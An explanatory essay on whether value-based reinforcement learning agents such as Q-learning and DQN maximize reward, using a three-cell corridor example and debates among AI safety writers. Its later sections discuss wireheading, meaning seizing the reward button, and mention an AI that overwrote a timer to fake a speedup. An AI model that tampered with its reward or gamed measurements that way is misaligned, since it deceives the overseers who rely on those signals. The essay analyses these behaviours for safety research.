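# Greedy Choice over Learned Q-Values: Do Value-Based Agents Maximize Reward?

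## Value-based and policy-gradient agents

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, acts, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Over many rounds, it adjusts how it acts so that it receives more reward. Standard applications include board games, video games and autonomous vehicles.

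A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods for finding a good policy into two families. Value-based methods estimate how much reward each action will lead to and then derive a policy from the estimates. Policy search works on the policy directly, without these estimates. Its best-known form, the policy gradient, makes actions more probable in proportion to the reward that followed them.

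A value-based agent forecasts the future reward of every option and takes the option with the highest forecast, so it seems to be the clearest case of a machine that maximizes reward. A policy-gradient agent computes only the probability of choosing each option. Whether a value-based agent does maximize reward depends on what its forecasts are and how much they affect its behaviour, so the definitions come first.

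### Returns and Q-values

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the quantity to maximize is a sum over time. The return from time $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller it is, the less a late reward counts.

In a small example, three cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from the left, with a coin on a red tile just beyond cell 3. The agent can move left or right. Moving right from cell 3 takes the coin, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run of the task). No other move earns a reward, and moving left from cell 1 leaves the agent where it is. The tile is always red, but the reward is for taking the coin and does not depend on the tile's colour. The discount is 0.9, so an agent that walks straight from cell 1 to the coin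 receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.

The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking it. Expected returns depend on what the agent does afterwards, so the definition has to name a policy $\pi$:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then act by } \pi\,]$$

The first action can be any action, even one that $\pi$ would never choose. If $\pi$ moves left or right at random with equal probability, moving right from cell 1 has a Q-value of only about 0.47, because the agent will then wander back and forth on its way to the coin.

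The optimal Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It obeys the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. If the optimal values at the next state were known, the best choice there would be the action with the highest value. The value of the current action is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of that best next action. For a fixed policy, the same equation holds with the maximum replaced by an average over the policy's actions.

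In the three-cell world, we can solve the equation by hand, working backwards from the coin. Moving right from cell 3 ends the episode with a reward of 1, so its value is 1. Moving right from cell 2 gives no reward and leads to cell 3, where the best action has a value of 1, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving right from cell 1 has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving left from cell 3 leads to cell 2, where the best action has a value of 0.9, so its value is also 0.81. Moving left from cell 1 or cell 2 ends in cell 1, where the best action has a value of 0.81, so each of these moves has a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

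| Cell | Left, $Q^*$ | Right, $Q^*$ | Left, random policy | Right, random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.386 | 0.472 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.386 | 0.662 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.472 | 1 |

The values for moving left are high because $Q^*$ assumes perfect play after the first move, so a step in the wrong direction only delays the reward. Left is worse than right here only because of the discount. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a similar corridor in which the far end also terminates the episode. With a discount of 1, every action in his corridor from which the agent can still reach the goal has the same value, so the agent can't use these values to choose a direction. With a discount of 0, only the final step towards the goal has any value.

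Greedy selection means taking the action with the highest Q-value, also called the argmax. Greedy selection over the exact $Q^*$ provably yields the maximum expected return from every state. By the policy improvement theorem, acting greedily on the exact Q-values of any policy gives a policy at least as good as the original. In the table, for example, the random policy's values are far from $Q^*$, but right has a higher value than left in every cell, so an agent that acted greedily on them would walk straight to the coin. Both results assume exact Q-values, but a learning agent has only estimates.

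### Q-learning and the deep Q-network

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, builds up estimates of $Q^*$ from experience. The agent starts with a table of arbitrary numbers, say zeros. Each time it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, it shifts one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. The expression $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the temporal-difference (TD) target, which is the reward just observed plus the discounted estimate for the next state. When the episode ends, the target is the reward alone. The update uses the Bellman equation as a learning rule, with the agent's current estimate in place of the unknown true value. Bootstrapping means training an estimate towards a target that contains another of the learner's own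 estimates.

Suppose an agent in the three-cell world has a step size of 1 and happens to move right three times in each episode. In the first episode, the entries for cells 1 and 2 stay at 0 because the estimates ahead of them are still 0, and only the entry for moving right from cell 3 changes, to 1. In the second episode, the entry for moving right from cell 2 becomes 0.9, and in the third, the entry for moving right from cell 1 becomes 0.81. The coin's value moves back one cell per episode. The entries for moving left are still 0 because the agent has not tried those moves.

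For that reason the agent must sometimes take actions other than the one it currently rates highest. Usually it does this through $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, acting at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise taking the action with the highest Q-value. The TD target uses the highest estimated Q-value in the next state, whatever action the agent takes there, so Q-learning can estimate the values of greedy play while the agent explores. The estimates converge to $Q^*$ if the agent keeps a table with one entry per state-action pair, visits every pair infinitely often, and shrinks its step sizes at a suitable rate.

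No table can hold an entry for every possible screen of a video game. The deep Q-network, or DQN, puts a neural network in the table's place. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such networks on seven Atari games from raw pixels. With the same architecture and settings throughout, they beat earlier methods on six games and an expert human player on three. The full algorithm, including a second network that DQN acquired in its 2015 version, repeats this cycle:

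1. The value network, with weights $\theta$, takes in the current state (for Atari, the last four frames in greyscale) and outputs one Q-value for each available action.
2. The agent picks an action $\epsilon$-greedily. In the 2013 experiments $\epsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed there.
3. The agent stores the transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer, which holds the most recent million or so.
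4. It draws a small random batch of stored transitions, 32 at a time in 2013.
5. For each of them it computes the TD target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$, or $y = r$ if the episode ended there. The weights $\theta^-$ belong to the target network, an older copy of the value network.
6. It adjusts $\theta$ by a gradient step that shrinks the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$, treating $y$ as a constant.
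7. At regular intervals it copies $\theta$ into $\theta^-$.

The replay buffer lets the agent learn from each transition many times. It also breaks up a feedback loop described by Mnih and colleagues. If the agent currently favours moving left, new data come mostly from the left of the screen, and if it switches to favouring right, the data shift to the right. The target network is needed because, without it, every update to the network also shifts the target, which Murphy compares to a network "chasing its own tail". *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reports that using both dramatically improves DQN's performance. They do not remove the instability completely, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists bootstrapping with a neural network that keeps changing as the method's central difficulty.

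When training their network on Atari games, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 to keep the size of the errors comparable across games. The network's Q-values therefore estimated the discounted sum of these clipped rewards, in which an event worth ten points counted the same as one worth a thousand.

At test time, learning stops and the experimenters turn exploration off or reduce it to a very low rate. The agent runs the network on each state and takes the action with the highest output.

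### REINFORCE

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the classic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE. Here the parameters $\theta$ determine the action probabilities $\pi(a \mid s;\theta)$ directly. The agent plays out an episode, computes the return that followed each action, and updates:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\theta)$$

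The gradient term is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the chosen action more probable. The return $G_t$ scales the move, so an action followed by a large return gets a large push and an action followed by nothing gets none. Williams showed that these adjustments lie, on average, along the gradient of expected reward. (The exact gradient for discounted returns carries a further factor of $\gamma^t$, which practitioners commonly drop.)

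A simple policy of this kind stores a number $h(s,a)$, a preference, for each action in each state, and turns preferences into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{h(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{h(s,b)}}$$

Suppose all preferences in the three-cell world start at 0, so left and right each have probability 0.5, and the agent walks straight from cell 1 to the coin. The returns after its three moves are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. For the softmax, the gradient with respect to the chosen action's preference is 1 minus that action's probability, here 0.5, and for the other action it is −0.5. With a step size of 1, the preferences for moving right become 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5, and those for moving left become the negatives of these. The probability of moving right rises to 0.69 in cell 1, 0.71 in cell 2 and 0.73 in cell 3.

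This rule also makes moves to the left more probable if the agent later reaches the coin. For example, a step left in cell 1 followed by three steps right has a return of 0.729. But the rule reinforces moves to the right more strongly, so with small step sizes and many episodes, the policy comes to favor them.

Policy-gradient methods converge to a local optimum for many kinds of policy. They can also handle continuous actions, such as steering angles, because, unlike value-based methods, they don't need to find a maximum over actions. But returns vary a good deal from episode to episode, which can make learning slow. Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, and use a learned value estimate, the critic, to guide its updates. Buffet and colleagues therefore treat actor-critic methods as a form of policy search.

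### What each agent has stored

Suppose both agents train on the three-cell task until they have learned it. The value-based agent then stores the $Q^*$ table or a close approximation, with values such as 0.81 for right and 0.729 for left in cell 1. The policy-gradient agent stores preferences instead. If training stops when the probability of moving right is about 0.99 in every cell, its preferences in each cell are about 2.3 for right and −2.3 for left. More training would push them further apart without limit.

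A Q-value estimates return, so it can be wrong. An entry of 5 in cell 1 would be an error, because no way of acting in this world earns a return above 1. A preference doesn't estimate anything, so a preference of 5 is neither correct nor incorrect. Only the difference between the two preferences in a cell affects the probabilities, so adding 1,000 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. During learning, the policy-gradient agent multiplied each update by a return, but it did not store the returns afterwards. The value-based agent still stores estimates on the scale of reward and uses them at every step.

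Value-based and policy-gradient methods are both model-free, meaning they learn from sampled transitions without building a model of how the environment works. Neither agent has a map of the corridor or a prediction that a coin will appear at the end, and the value-based agent has one number for each move.

The two agents behave almost indistinguishably, and both head for the coin when placed in cell 1. The value-based agent compares two predicted returns and takes the action with the larger one, while the policy-gradient agent samples its action from a probability distribution shaped by past returns. Does that comparison make the value-based agent a reward maximizer in a sense that the policy-gradient agent is not?

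## What it means to call an agent a reward maximizer

Whether a value-based agent is a "reward maximizer" depends on what the phrase means. It can mean that training optimized the agent for reward, that the agent is optimal for reward, or that the agent is itself optimizing for reward. AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan drew this distinction in a 2024 comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a forum post by Alex Turner. Chan remarked that people easily lose track of the difference in conversation because the wording is so similar.

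### Optimized for, optimal for, optimizing for

"Optimized for reward" describes an agent's history, meaning that a training process adjusted it to earn more reward. REINFORCE does this directly, while Q-learning does it less directly, by improving the accuracy of the predictions that the agent compares. This difference came up in the comments on Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that deep reinforcement learning typically updates the policy using an estimate of the reward gradient. Turner answered that this describes plain policy gradients "but not DQN".

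An agent is optimal for reward if no other policy has a higher expected return in the given environment. A one-line program that always moves right is optimal in the three-cell world, although nobody trained it and it contains no information about the coin. A trained agent, meanwhile, can be far from optimal. After its first episode, the Q-learning agent has an entry of 1 for moving right from cell 3 and zeros everywhere else. Its two entries for cell 1 are therefore tied, and if it breaks ties by moving left, it will stay in cell 1 forever.

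An agent is "optimizing for reward" when it selects actions for their effect on reward, even if it does so badly. A gambler who picks every bet to win money, but loses with bets that are far from optimal, is still optimizing for money.

Chan thinks people make two mistakes here. They infer how a policy selects its actions from the objective that the trainers used to select the policy, and they treat the result of an optimization process as if it were the best possible solution. He finds the second mistake in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's discussion of wireheading, which means getting reward by interfering with the reward mechanism, for example by seizing the button that a trainer presses to give reward. An agent that wireheads may well get more reward than one that doesn't, so the optimal policy may wirehead, but it doesn't follow that training will arrive at that policy.

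Turner argues that we can't conclude from selection alone that optimizing an agent for reward even tends to produce an agent that optimizes for reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans mostly pursue other things. He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always goes with it. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

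Christiano objected that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the former over time. Steve Byrnes replied that an agent which encounters the task and the reward together early in training might come to pursue either or both. Lukas Finnveden added that small, frequent differences between reward and any other target would give reward-seeking an advantage. These positions are largely compatible, because they all depend on whether reward and the other possible targets ever diverge during training. In the three-cell world, the coin, the red tile and the reward are always in the same place, so nothing in training favours an agent that pursues one over an agent that pursues another.

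### Reward optimizers and explicit maximizers

Turner defines the "reward optimizer" he is arguing against by its behaviour. It gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his example, where the task is eating pizza, it would take the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. He adds that an agent can meet this definition without containing any representation of reward or any process that searches for it. To apply the definition, an experimenter offers the agent this choice and observes which option it takes.

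An explicit maximizer is a system that computes a quantity for each option and picks the option with the highest. The quantity can be anything, and one has to look inside the system to apply the definition. Several people in these debates use a definition like this. A contributor to the forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* uses Wikipedia's definition of optimization, which is selecting the best element from a set of alternatives by some criterion. By that standard, he counts best-of-n sampling as optimization. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers, a second network scores them, and the system returns the top one.

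A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* distinguishes direct from amortised optimization. A direct optimizer searches for a high-scoring option when it chooses, while an amortised one relies on rules of thumb learned in training. A DQN does some of each. It directly compares the values of its actions, but it has only a handful of actions, and the values are amortised estimates that the network produces without simulating where each action would lead.

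An explicit maximizer, which computes a number for each option and takes the highest, need not be a reward optimizer. An example is the trained value-based agent in the three-cell world with its learning switched off. The coin is still on the red tile at the right-hand end, but taking it now pays nothing, while a button just beyond cell 1 pays 1. In cell 2, the agent computes 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left, so it goes right and takes the coin, completing the task but earning no reward.

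The converse fails too. The thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives an example with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. Suppose experimenters use REINFORCE to train a recurrent network, which has a memory, and feed it the history of its own rewards. They then freeze the weights and swap the levers. After perhaps five pulls without a reward, the network changes levers, whereas a simple network without that input keeps pulling the old one. The contributor adds that the recurrent network could be replaced by a one-line rule that repeats the last action if past rewards add up to enough and otherwise switches.

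This rule is a single if-statement and computes no score for either lever, but it still meets Turner's definition. If the task is to pull the left lever, and that lever paid before the swap, then afterwards only the right lever pays and the agent can no longer get the reward by doing the task. The rule soon moves to the right lever, choosing the reward over the task.

### Four quantities a value-based agent might maximize

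A value-based agent is an explicit maximizer by construction, which leaves open what it maximizes. A commenter on the forum post *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* separates two things that people call "the reward": the original reward function, and the number that the agent actually receives. More generally, reward sits in a chain of causes. In the three-cell world, the agent reaches the coin, the environment's rule turns this into a 1, the 1 arrives at the agent, the learning algorithm shifts an entry in the table, and the entry later affects a choice. At least four quantities along or beside this chain are candidates:

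- The reward signal as delivered, which is whatever number arrives after each move, from whatever source.
- The expected return in the training environment, which is what $Q^*$ gives for the corridor as it was during training.
- The network's output, or in this small world the table entry, which is the number the agent compares when it chooses.
- A correlate of reward, such as the red tile.

All four favour moving right in every cell of the original corridor, so an experimenter can't tell them apart from ordinary good performance and has to change something. In each of the following tests, the agent starts in cell 2. When something new lies beyond cell 1, moving left from cell 1 reaches it and ends the episode.

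In the coin test, the experimenter moves the coin just beyond cell 1 and leaves the red tile, now empty, at the right-hand end. The button test, described above, has a worthless coin on the right and a button that gives reward on the left. In the corruption test, the corridor stays the same, but the experimenter overwrites the entry for moving left from cell 2 with a 5. These tests don't separate the expected return in training from the red tile, so in a further test the experimenter moves the tile to the left and leaves the coin, which gives its usual reward, on the right.

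| What the agent maximizes | Coin test | Button test | Corruption test | Tile test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward as delivered | Left, to the coin | Left, to the button | Right, to the coin | Right, to the coin |
| Expected return in training | Right, to the empty tile | Right, to the worthless coin | Right, to the coin | Right, to the coin |
| Its own output | Right, to the empty tile | Right, to the worthless coin | Back and forth between cells 1 and 2 | Right, to the coin |
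| The red tile | Right, to the tile | Right, to the tile | Right, to the tile | Left, to the tile |

The table assumes that each agent knows what the experimenter has changed and succeeds at maximizing its quantity. The row for the agent's own output assumes a Q-table whose only input is the cell number. In the corruption test, this agent moves left from cell 2 because 5 is more than 0.9, then right from cell 1 because 0.81 is more than 0.729. It repeats these two moves forever and never receives any reward.

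The button test is a small case of wireheading, and the coin test is a small case of distributional shift, in which an agent is used in situations that differ from those it was trained in. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lists both among the reasons critics give for calling reinforcement learning inherently unsafe.

An agent that heads for the coin in the coin test may be pursuing the coin, wherever it lies, rather than reward. Such an agent would go left in the coin test and right in the button test, a pattern that matches no row of the table. Pursuing the coin is roughly what some people mean when they say that an AI "wants reward". In the comments on Turner's *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025), one reader says that by getting reward he means doing things that would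 make the untampered reward function give a higher value. He calls this weak reward optimization and doubts that the difference from the "true" kind matters much outside rare cases in which an AI can overwrite the number itself. Another reader disagrees, arguing that if an AI is going to pursue the delivered number, protecting the reward mechanism becomes more important and the worry that the AI will learn some other goal largely goes away.

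In practice, it can be hard to distinguish tampering with the reward from tampering with something the reward function reads, like a camera. A third reader asks about an AI that was supposed to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it showed zero seconds. He was told that a timer is an input, though there are probably edge cases.

Maximizing one's own output can also mean either choosing the action with the largest output in the current state or acting to make the outputs themselves large. Greedy selection does only the first, so adding 1,000 to every entry in the table would change none of its choices. An agent that did the second would seek out cells with large entries and, given the chance, fill its table with enormous numbers, but nothing in the argmax produces such behaviour.

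The corruption test is the easiest to predict for a real value-based agent. An agent that takes every action from its Q-values will, with learning off, follow those values even when they are false. The other rows of the table require some other way of choosing, which this agent lacks. Reward, the return in training and the red tile can affect its behaviour only through the Q-values, so the remaining question is which of them the Q-values track. The algorithm alone doesn't determine how a DQN that sees the whole screen will behave in the coin, button and tile tests, because moving a coin or a tile changes the input and may change the Q-values.

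### When learning continues

The agent's learning has been off so far, but when it is on, delivered reward can change the Q-values. Suppose the agent in the button test keeps updating with a step size of 1 and never explores. In the first episode, it walks to the worthless coin, and its Q-value for moving right from cell 3 falls from 1 to 0. In the second, it moves up and down the corridor while its old values shrink, until it happens to press the button. By the fourth episode at the latest, it walks straight to the button. The agent failed Turner's test for a reward optimizer when its Q-values were frozen, but it passes after a few episodes of learning. Learning also repairs the corrupted table, since one step left from cell 2 brings the false 5 back down to 0.729.

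A test of whether an agent maximizes reward has to specify whether "the agent" includes its learning algorithm. It also has to distinguish indifference to reward from ignorance of it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives the example of a person who hears that the cheese has been moved and can go directly to the new place, while a mouse may need several attempts. Like the mouse, the Q-learner has to find reward by trial and error. If it walks past a button that gives reward but that it has never pressed, this is weak evidence about what it would do once it had learned about the reward.

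Turner himself discusses a value-based method under which reward becomes the target. Value iteration keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world carried an enormous reward, that value would eventually spread back to the agent's current state, and the agent would set off to get the drug. This is guaranteed only if the table covers the whole world, which for a learning agent means trying everything. Turner points out that a real agent would soon destroy itself if it tried every action, so he thinks the convergence theorems are irrelevant to realistic systems. In a corridor of three cells, the agent finds the button almost at once, but in a large environment it might never press the button, and the reward would then never enter its Q-values.

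In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) notes that in standard theory reward is both the signal from which an agent learns and the quantity it is supposed to maximize. He proposes that humans learn from the signal but aim at some underlying value, and that the signal is evidence about this value, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. A person who knows that a button merely manufactures the signal can then discount it like an optical illusion. The Q-learner in the corridor can't do this because it has no estimate of an underlying value against which to check the signal. Its update rule treats a 1 from the button the same as a 1 from the coin.

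### What Turner's essay covers

Turner's essay is the best-known argument that reinforcement learning doesn't, in general, produce agents that optimize reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these may have nothing to do with reward. In September 2023, he added a note saying that the essay applies only to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its descendant PPO. He had acknowledged in the original text that the choice of algorithm might matter, although he expected the main lessons to hold more widely. In 2025, Turner wrote that he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because pretrained language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

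The 2023 note leaves open whether value-based agents maximize reward, and Turner has not conceded that they do. In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he denied that reward is the optimization target even of AlphaZero, which plays board games by searching through possible moves and rating the resulting positions with a learned value network. He argued that a search guided by learned ratings may pursue something that correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces. A critic replied that the search method is optimal in the limit, so it would correct any such preference as it looked further ahead.

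The critic's reply is about what AlphaZero would do with unlimited search, but Turner is talking about the program as it runs. The same reply can't be made for a DQN, because a DQN doesn't look ahead, so any case for calling it a reward maximizer has to rest on its Q-values.

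## The argument that choosing the highest Q-value is maximizing reward

The case for calling a value-based agent a reward maximizer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.
2. Training shapes the Q-values to predict return.
3. Whatever picks the option with the highest estimate of some quantity is maximizing that quantity.
4. Therefore, the agent maximizes return.

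The argument doesn't apply to REINFORCE, because REINFORCE's preferences don't estimate anything. It concludes that the trained agent is optimizing for reward. The weaker claim that training tends to raise the agent's reward is also true of REINFORCE.

### Bostrom and Chan on learned values

Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of highly capable AI. He wrote that solving reinforcement-learning problems typically involves creating "a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal", and that such a system tends towards wireheading as it becomes more intelligent. Turner quotes the passage in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* and calls it nonsense. He argues that in the most useful modern methods, reward only controls how strongly each update changes the network. He wrote in 2024 that reinforcement learning had never produced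 an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. He guesses that control theorists of the 1950s reasonably spoke of minimizing cost in their own problems, and that reinforcement-learning researchers adopted the phrase without checking whether it still applied.

Turner's account of reward fits policy gradients, where the return multiplies the update. It fits Q-learning less well, because the reward is part of the target that the Q-value moves towards. If an episode ends without any reward, REINFORCE changes nothing, while Q-learning lowers the final move's Q-value if it was above zero.

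Bostrom also had methods like Q-learning in mind. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* pointed to another passage in the book, about algorithms that gradually learn an evaluation function, such as a backgammon program that gets better at evaluating board positions. The function can assign values to states, state-action pairs or policies. A Q-value is the value of a state-action pair, so the passage covers value-based agents. According to Bostrom, such an agent acquires "increasingly accurate estimates of the instrumental values" of states and actions, meaning how useful they are as means to something else, rather than new final values. Insofar as the agent has a final goal, he writes, that goal is always to maximize future reward.

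On this view, moving right from cell 1 is worth 0.81 because it leads to a reward of 1 two moves later, so the number isn't evidence that the agent values moving right for its own sake. This describes well how the Q-values change during training. If the experimenter doubled the reward for the coin, further learning would double every entry in the table.

Bostrom expects wireheading in an agent whose model of the world is sophisticated enough for the agent to discover that way of getting reward. A DQN has no model of the world, so this prediction doesn't apply to it, although his description of learned values does.

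Chan made a related point in his comment on Turner's post, where he listed the reasons he remembered people giving in 2017 and 2018 for moving from "reinforcement learning optimizes agents for X" to "reinforcement learning produces agents that optimize for X". One reason was that the most hyped results of the mid-2010s came from DQN and from AlphaGo and its successors. Chan wrote that these methods produce policies with an internal component that searches for actions that maximize "some learned objective". He thinks people understandably expected future AI to work the same way, but this turned out to be wrong, since almost everyone now trains large language models with variants of policy gradients.

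Chan's claim is more cautious than Bostrom's. He describes a component that maximizes a learned objective, and he puts "reward" in quotation marks when he describes it. One can accept that a DQN contains such a component and still doubt that its learned objective is reward.

### The agent's choice and the training target

The premise that the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value is true by construction, apart from ties and random exploration. With most trained networks, researchers have to work out how the network chooses by studying its behaviour or internals, but here the last step is a readable line of code.

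But choosing the highest Q-value is only the last step. An image classifier also computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. It explicitly maximizes its own scores, but we don't conclude from this that it is trying to bring anything about. A policy-gradient agent that always takes its most probable action performs an argmax too. The argument therefore depends on what the Q-values measure.

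The premise about training describes the designers' aim. The conclusion requires the stronger claim that the trained numbers actually are predictions of return, and whether that is true depends on which rewards and which actions we mean.

With the clipped rewards of the 2013 Atari experiments, a DQN that had learned its target perfectly would prefer two events worth ten points each to a single event worth a thousand, if all were equally close. It would maximize the clipped return while giving up most of the game score, so "the agent maximizes reward" can be true of the training reward without being true of the score.

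Some entries in a Q-table may be initial values that were never updated, rather than predictions. In the three-cell world, the agent always happened to move right, so its entries for moving left stayed at zero. Greedy selection still compares those zeros with the learned entries. If every entry had started at 2, the agent would now move left in every cell, because the entries for moving left would still be 2 while those for moving right would have fallen.

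### Maximizing an estimate of return

The third premise is the most doubtful because it equates maximizing an estimate with maximizing the quantity being estimated. A value-based agent picks the action with the highest learned Q-value, but maximizing return means picking the action with the highest true value, $Q^*$, which may be a different action.

Suppose that every learned Q-value is within $\delta$ of the true one. In any single state, the agent can lose at most $2\delta$ by its choice, which happens if it underestimates the best action by $\delta$ and overestimates the chosen one by $\delta$. But it may lose that much at every step. If $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return available from state $s$, and $V_{\text{greedy}}(s)$ is what the greedy agent gets, then:

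$$V^*(s) - V_{\text{greedy}}(s) \le 2\delta + \gamma\,2\delta + \gamma^2\,2\delta + \dots = \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With exact Q-values, the loss is zero and the premise does no harm. When the Q-values are inexact and the discount is 0.9, the loss can be up to 20 times the error. In the three-cell world, an error of 0.05 in each of two entries is enough to reduce the agent's return from 0.81 to 0. If the entry for moving left from cell 1 is raised to 0.779 and the entry for moving right is lowered to 0.76, the agent picks the higher entry every time and stays in cell 1 forever.

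In a forum reply to the writer Gwern Branwen, collected in *All of gwern's Comments + Replies*, the user faul_sname considers an agent that estimates how many stamps each action would collect and takes the action with the highest estimate. According to faul_sname, this is the best-performing policy only if the agent's internal model is highly accurate, nothing in the environment exploits the model's errors, and no rule that is easier to find gets better results for the same amount of computation. He doesn't expect all three conditions to hold outside toy problems. If the model is inaccurate, he adds, the agent will take actions that turn out much worse than it estimated, because picking the highest of several uncertain estimates favours those that are too high.

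A defender of the argument can answer that everyone has to choose using estimates, so if acting on an estimate ruled out maximizing the quantity being estimated, nobody could maximize anything. An investor who buys the fund with the highest forecast is, like the losing gambler, trying to maximize her return even if the forecast is bad.

This is true, but the investor's forecast counts as an estimate of her return because she would revise it if she got new evidence about that return. If she learned that it contained a typing error, she would drop the fund. A value-based agent with its learning switched off can't revise its Q-values. In the corruption test, it keeps acting on the false 5 for moving left from cell 2 however many times it fails to get a reward, because only learning can correct the entry. So the learning algorithm ties a Q-value to return, while greedy selection only compares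 Q-values. The premise is plausible for an agent that is still learning, but it doesn't hold in general for a frozen one.

Other critics of Turner's post defended Bostrom by pointing to the purpose of these methods. One commented that Q-values estimate how an action affects the sum of future rewards, rather than being rewards themselves, and that methods using them are attempts to maximize that sum more consistently than pure REINFORCE does. A later reviewer of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* granted that deep learning often settles on a policy that isn't optimal for reward, but didn't find this reassuring. He argued that researchers design reinforcement-learning algorithms to maximize reward, and that imperfect learning is unlikely to make an AI safe if it would be dangerous with perfect learning. He compared the opposite view to hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because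 the equations leave out some errors.

Both comments are about what the designers want, and the reviewer is mainly concerned with how worried people should be. Neither comment shows that an agent with imperfect Q-values still aims at reward. Some errors make an agent worse at getting reward, while others make it pursue something else, such as an empty red tile.

### Comparing outputs and searching through outcomes

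Chan's comment groups DQN with AlphaGo as systems that search for good actions. In a DQN, this search consists of finding the largest of a few numbers, at most 18 in an Atari game. The network doesn't represent what would happen after each action, so the agent has no outcomes to compare.

Brunskill's lecture slides on tree search, *Lecture 13* (2026), describe how a program can search through outcomes. The program builds a tree with the current state at its root, using a model of the environment to work out which states could follow, and which could follow those. From the tree it can compute the optimal Q-values for the current state without solving the rest of the problem. Greedy selection over a policy's Q-values amounts to one step of policy improvement, and Brunskill presents search as a way to do better than one step. But search takes a lot of computation. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions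 and a depth of $H$ moves, the tree grows as $(|S||A|)^H$, which is already 216 for three states, two actions and three moves.

If the Q-values are exact, a search adds nothing. Comparing 0.81 with 0.729 in cell 1 leads to the same move as examining every path through the corridor. The two methods can differ when the Q-values are wrong, as in the table with the false 5. Suppose the agent has an accurate model of the corridor and looks some number of moves ahead. It adds up the discounted rewards along each path and values the cell where the path stops using that cell's highest entry in the table.

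Without looking ahead, the agent goes back and forth between cells 1 and 2. If it looks one move ahead, it chooses correctly in cell 2, because moving left leads to cell 1, where the best entry is only 0.81. But in cell 3 it now moves left, because that leads to cell 2, where the best entry is the false 5, and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 is more than the 1 for taking the coin. So the agent goes back and forth between cells 2 and 3 and still never gets a reward.

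Looking further ahead shrinks the error, since each additional move discounts the 5 once more. After 16 moves, the 5 is worth about 0.93, which is less than the coin. The agent has to look 18 moves ahead before it favours moving right in every cell, and a program that checked every sequence of that length would have to check up to 262,144. Without enough search, the false entry determines what the agent does instead of the rewards in the model, even though the model is perfect.

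### The dispute over AlphaZero

AlphaZero lies between these extremes. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position and explores the promising ones most. The classic version evaluates a position by playing random moves to the end of the game, so every evaluation uses a real result. AlphaZero usually stops earlier and uses an estimate from its value network, so a real win or loss enters the calculation only where the search reaches the end of a game.

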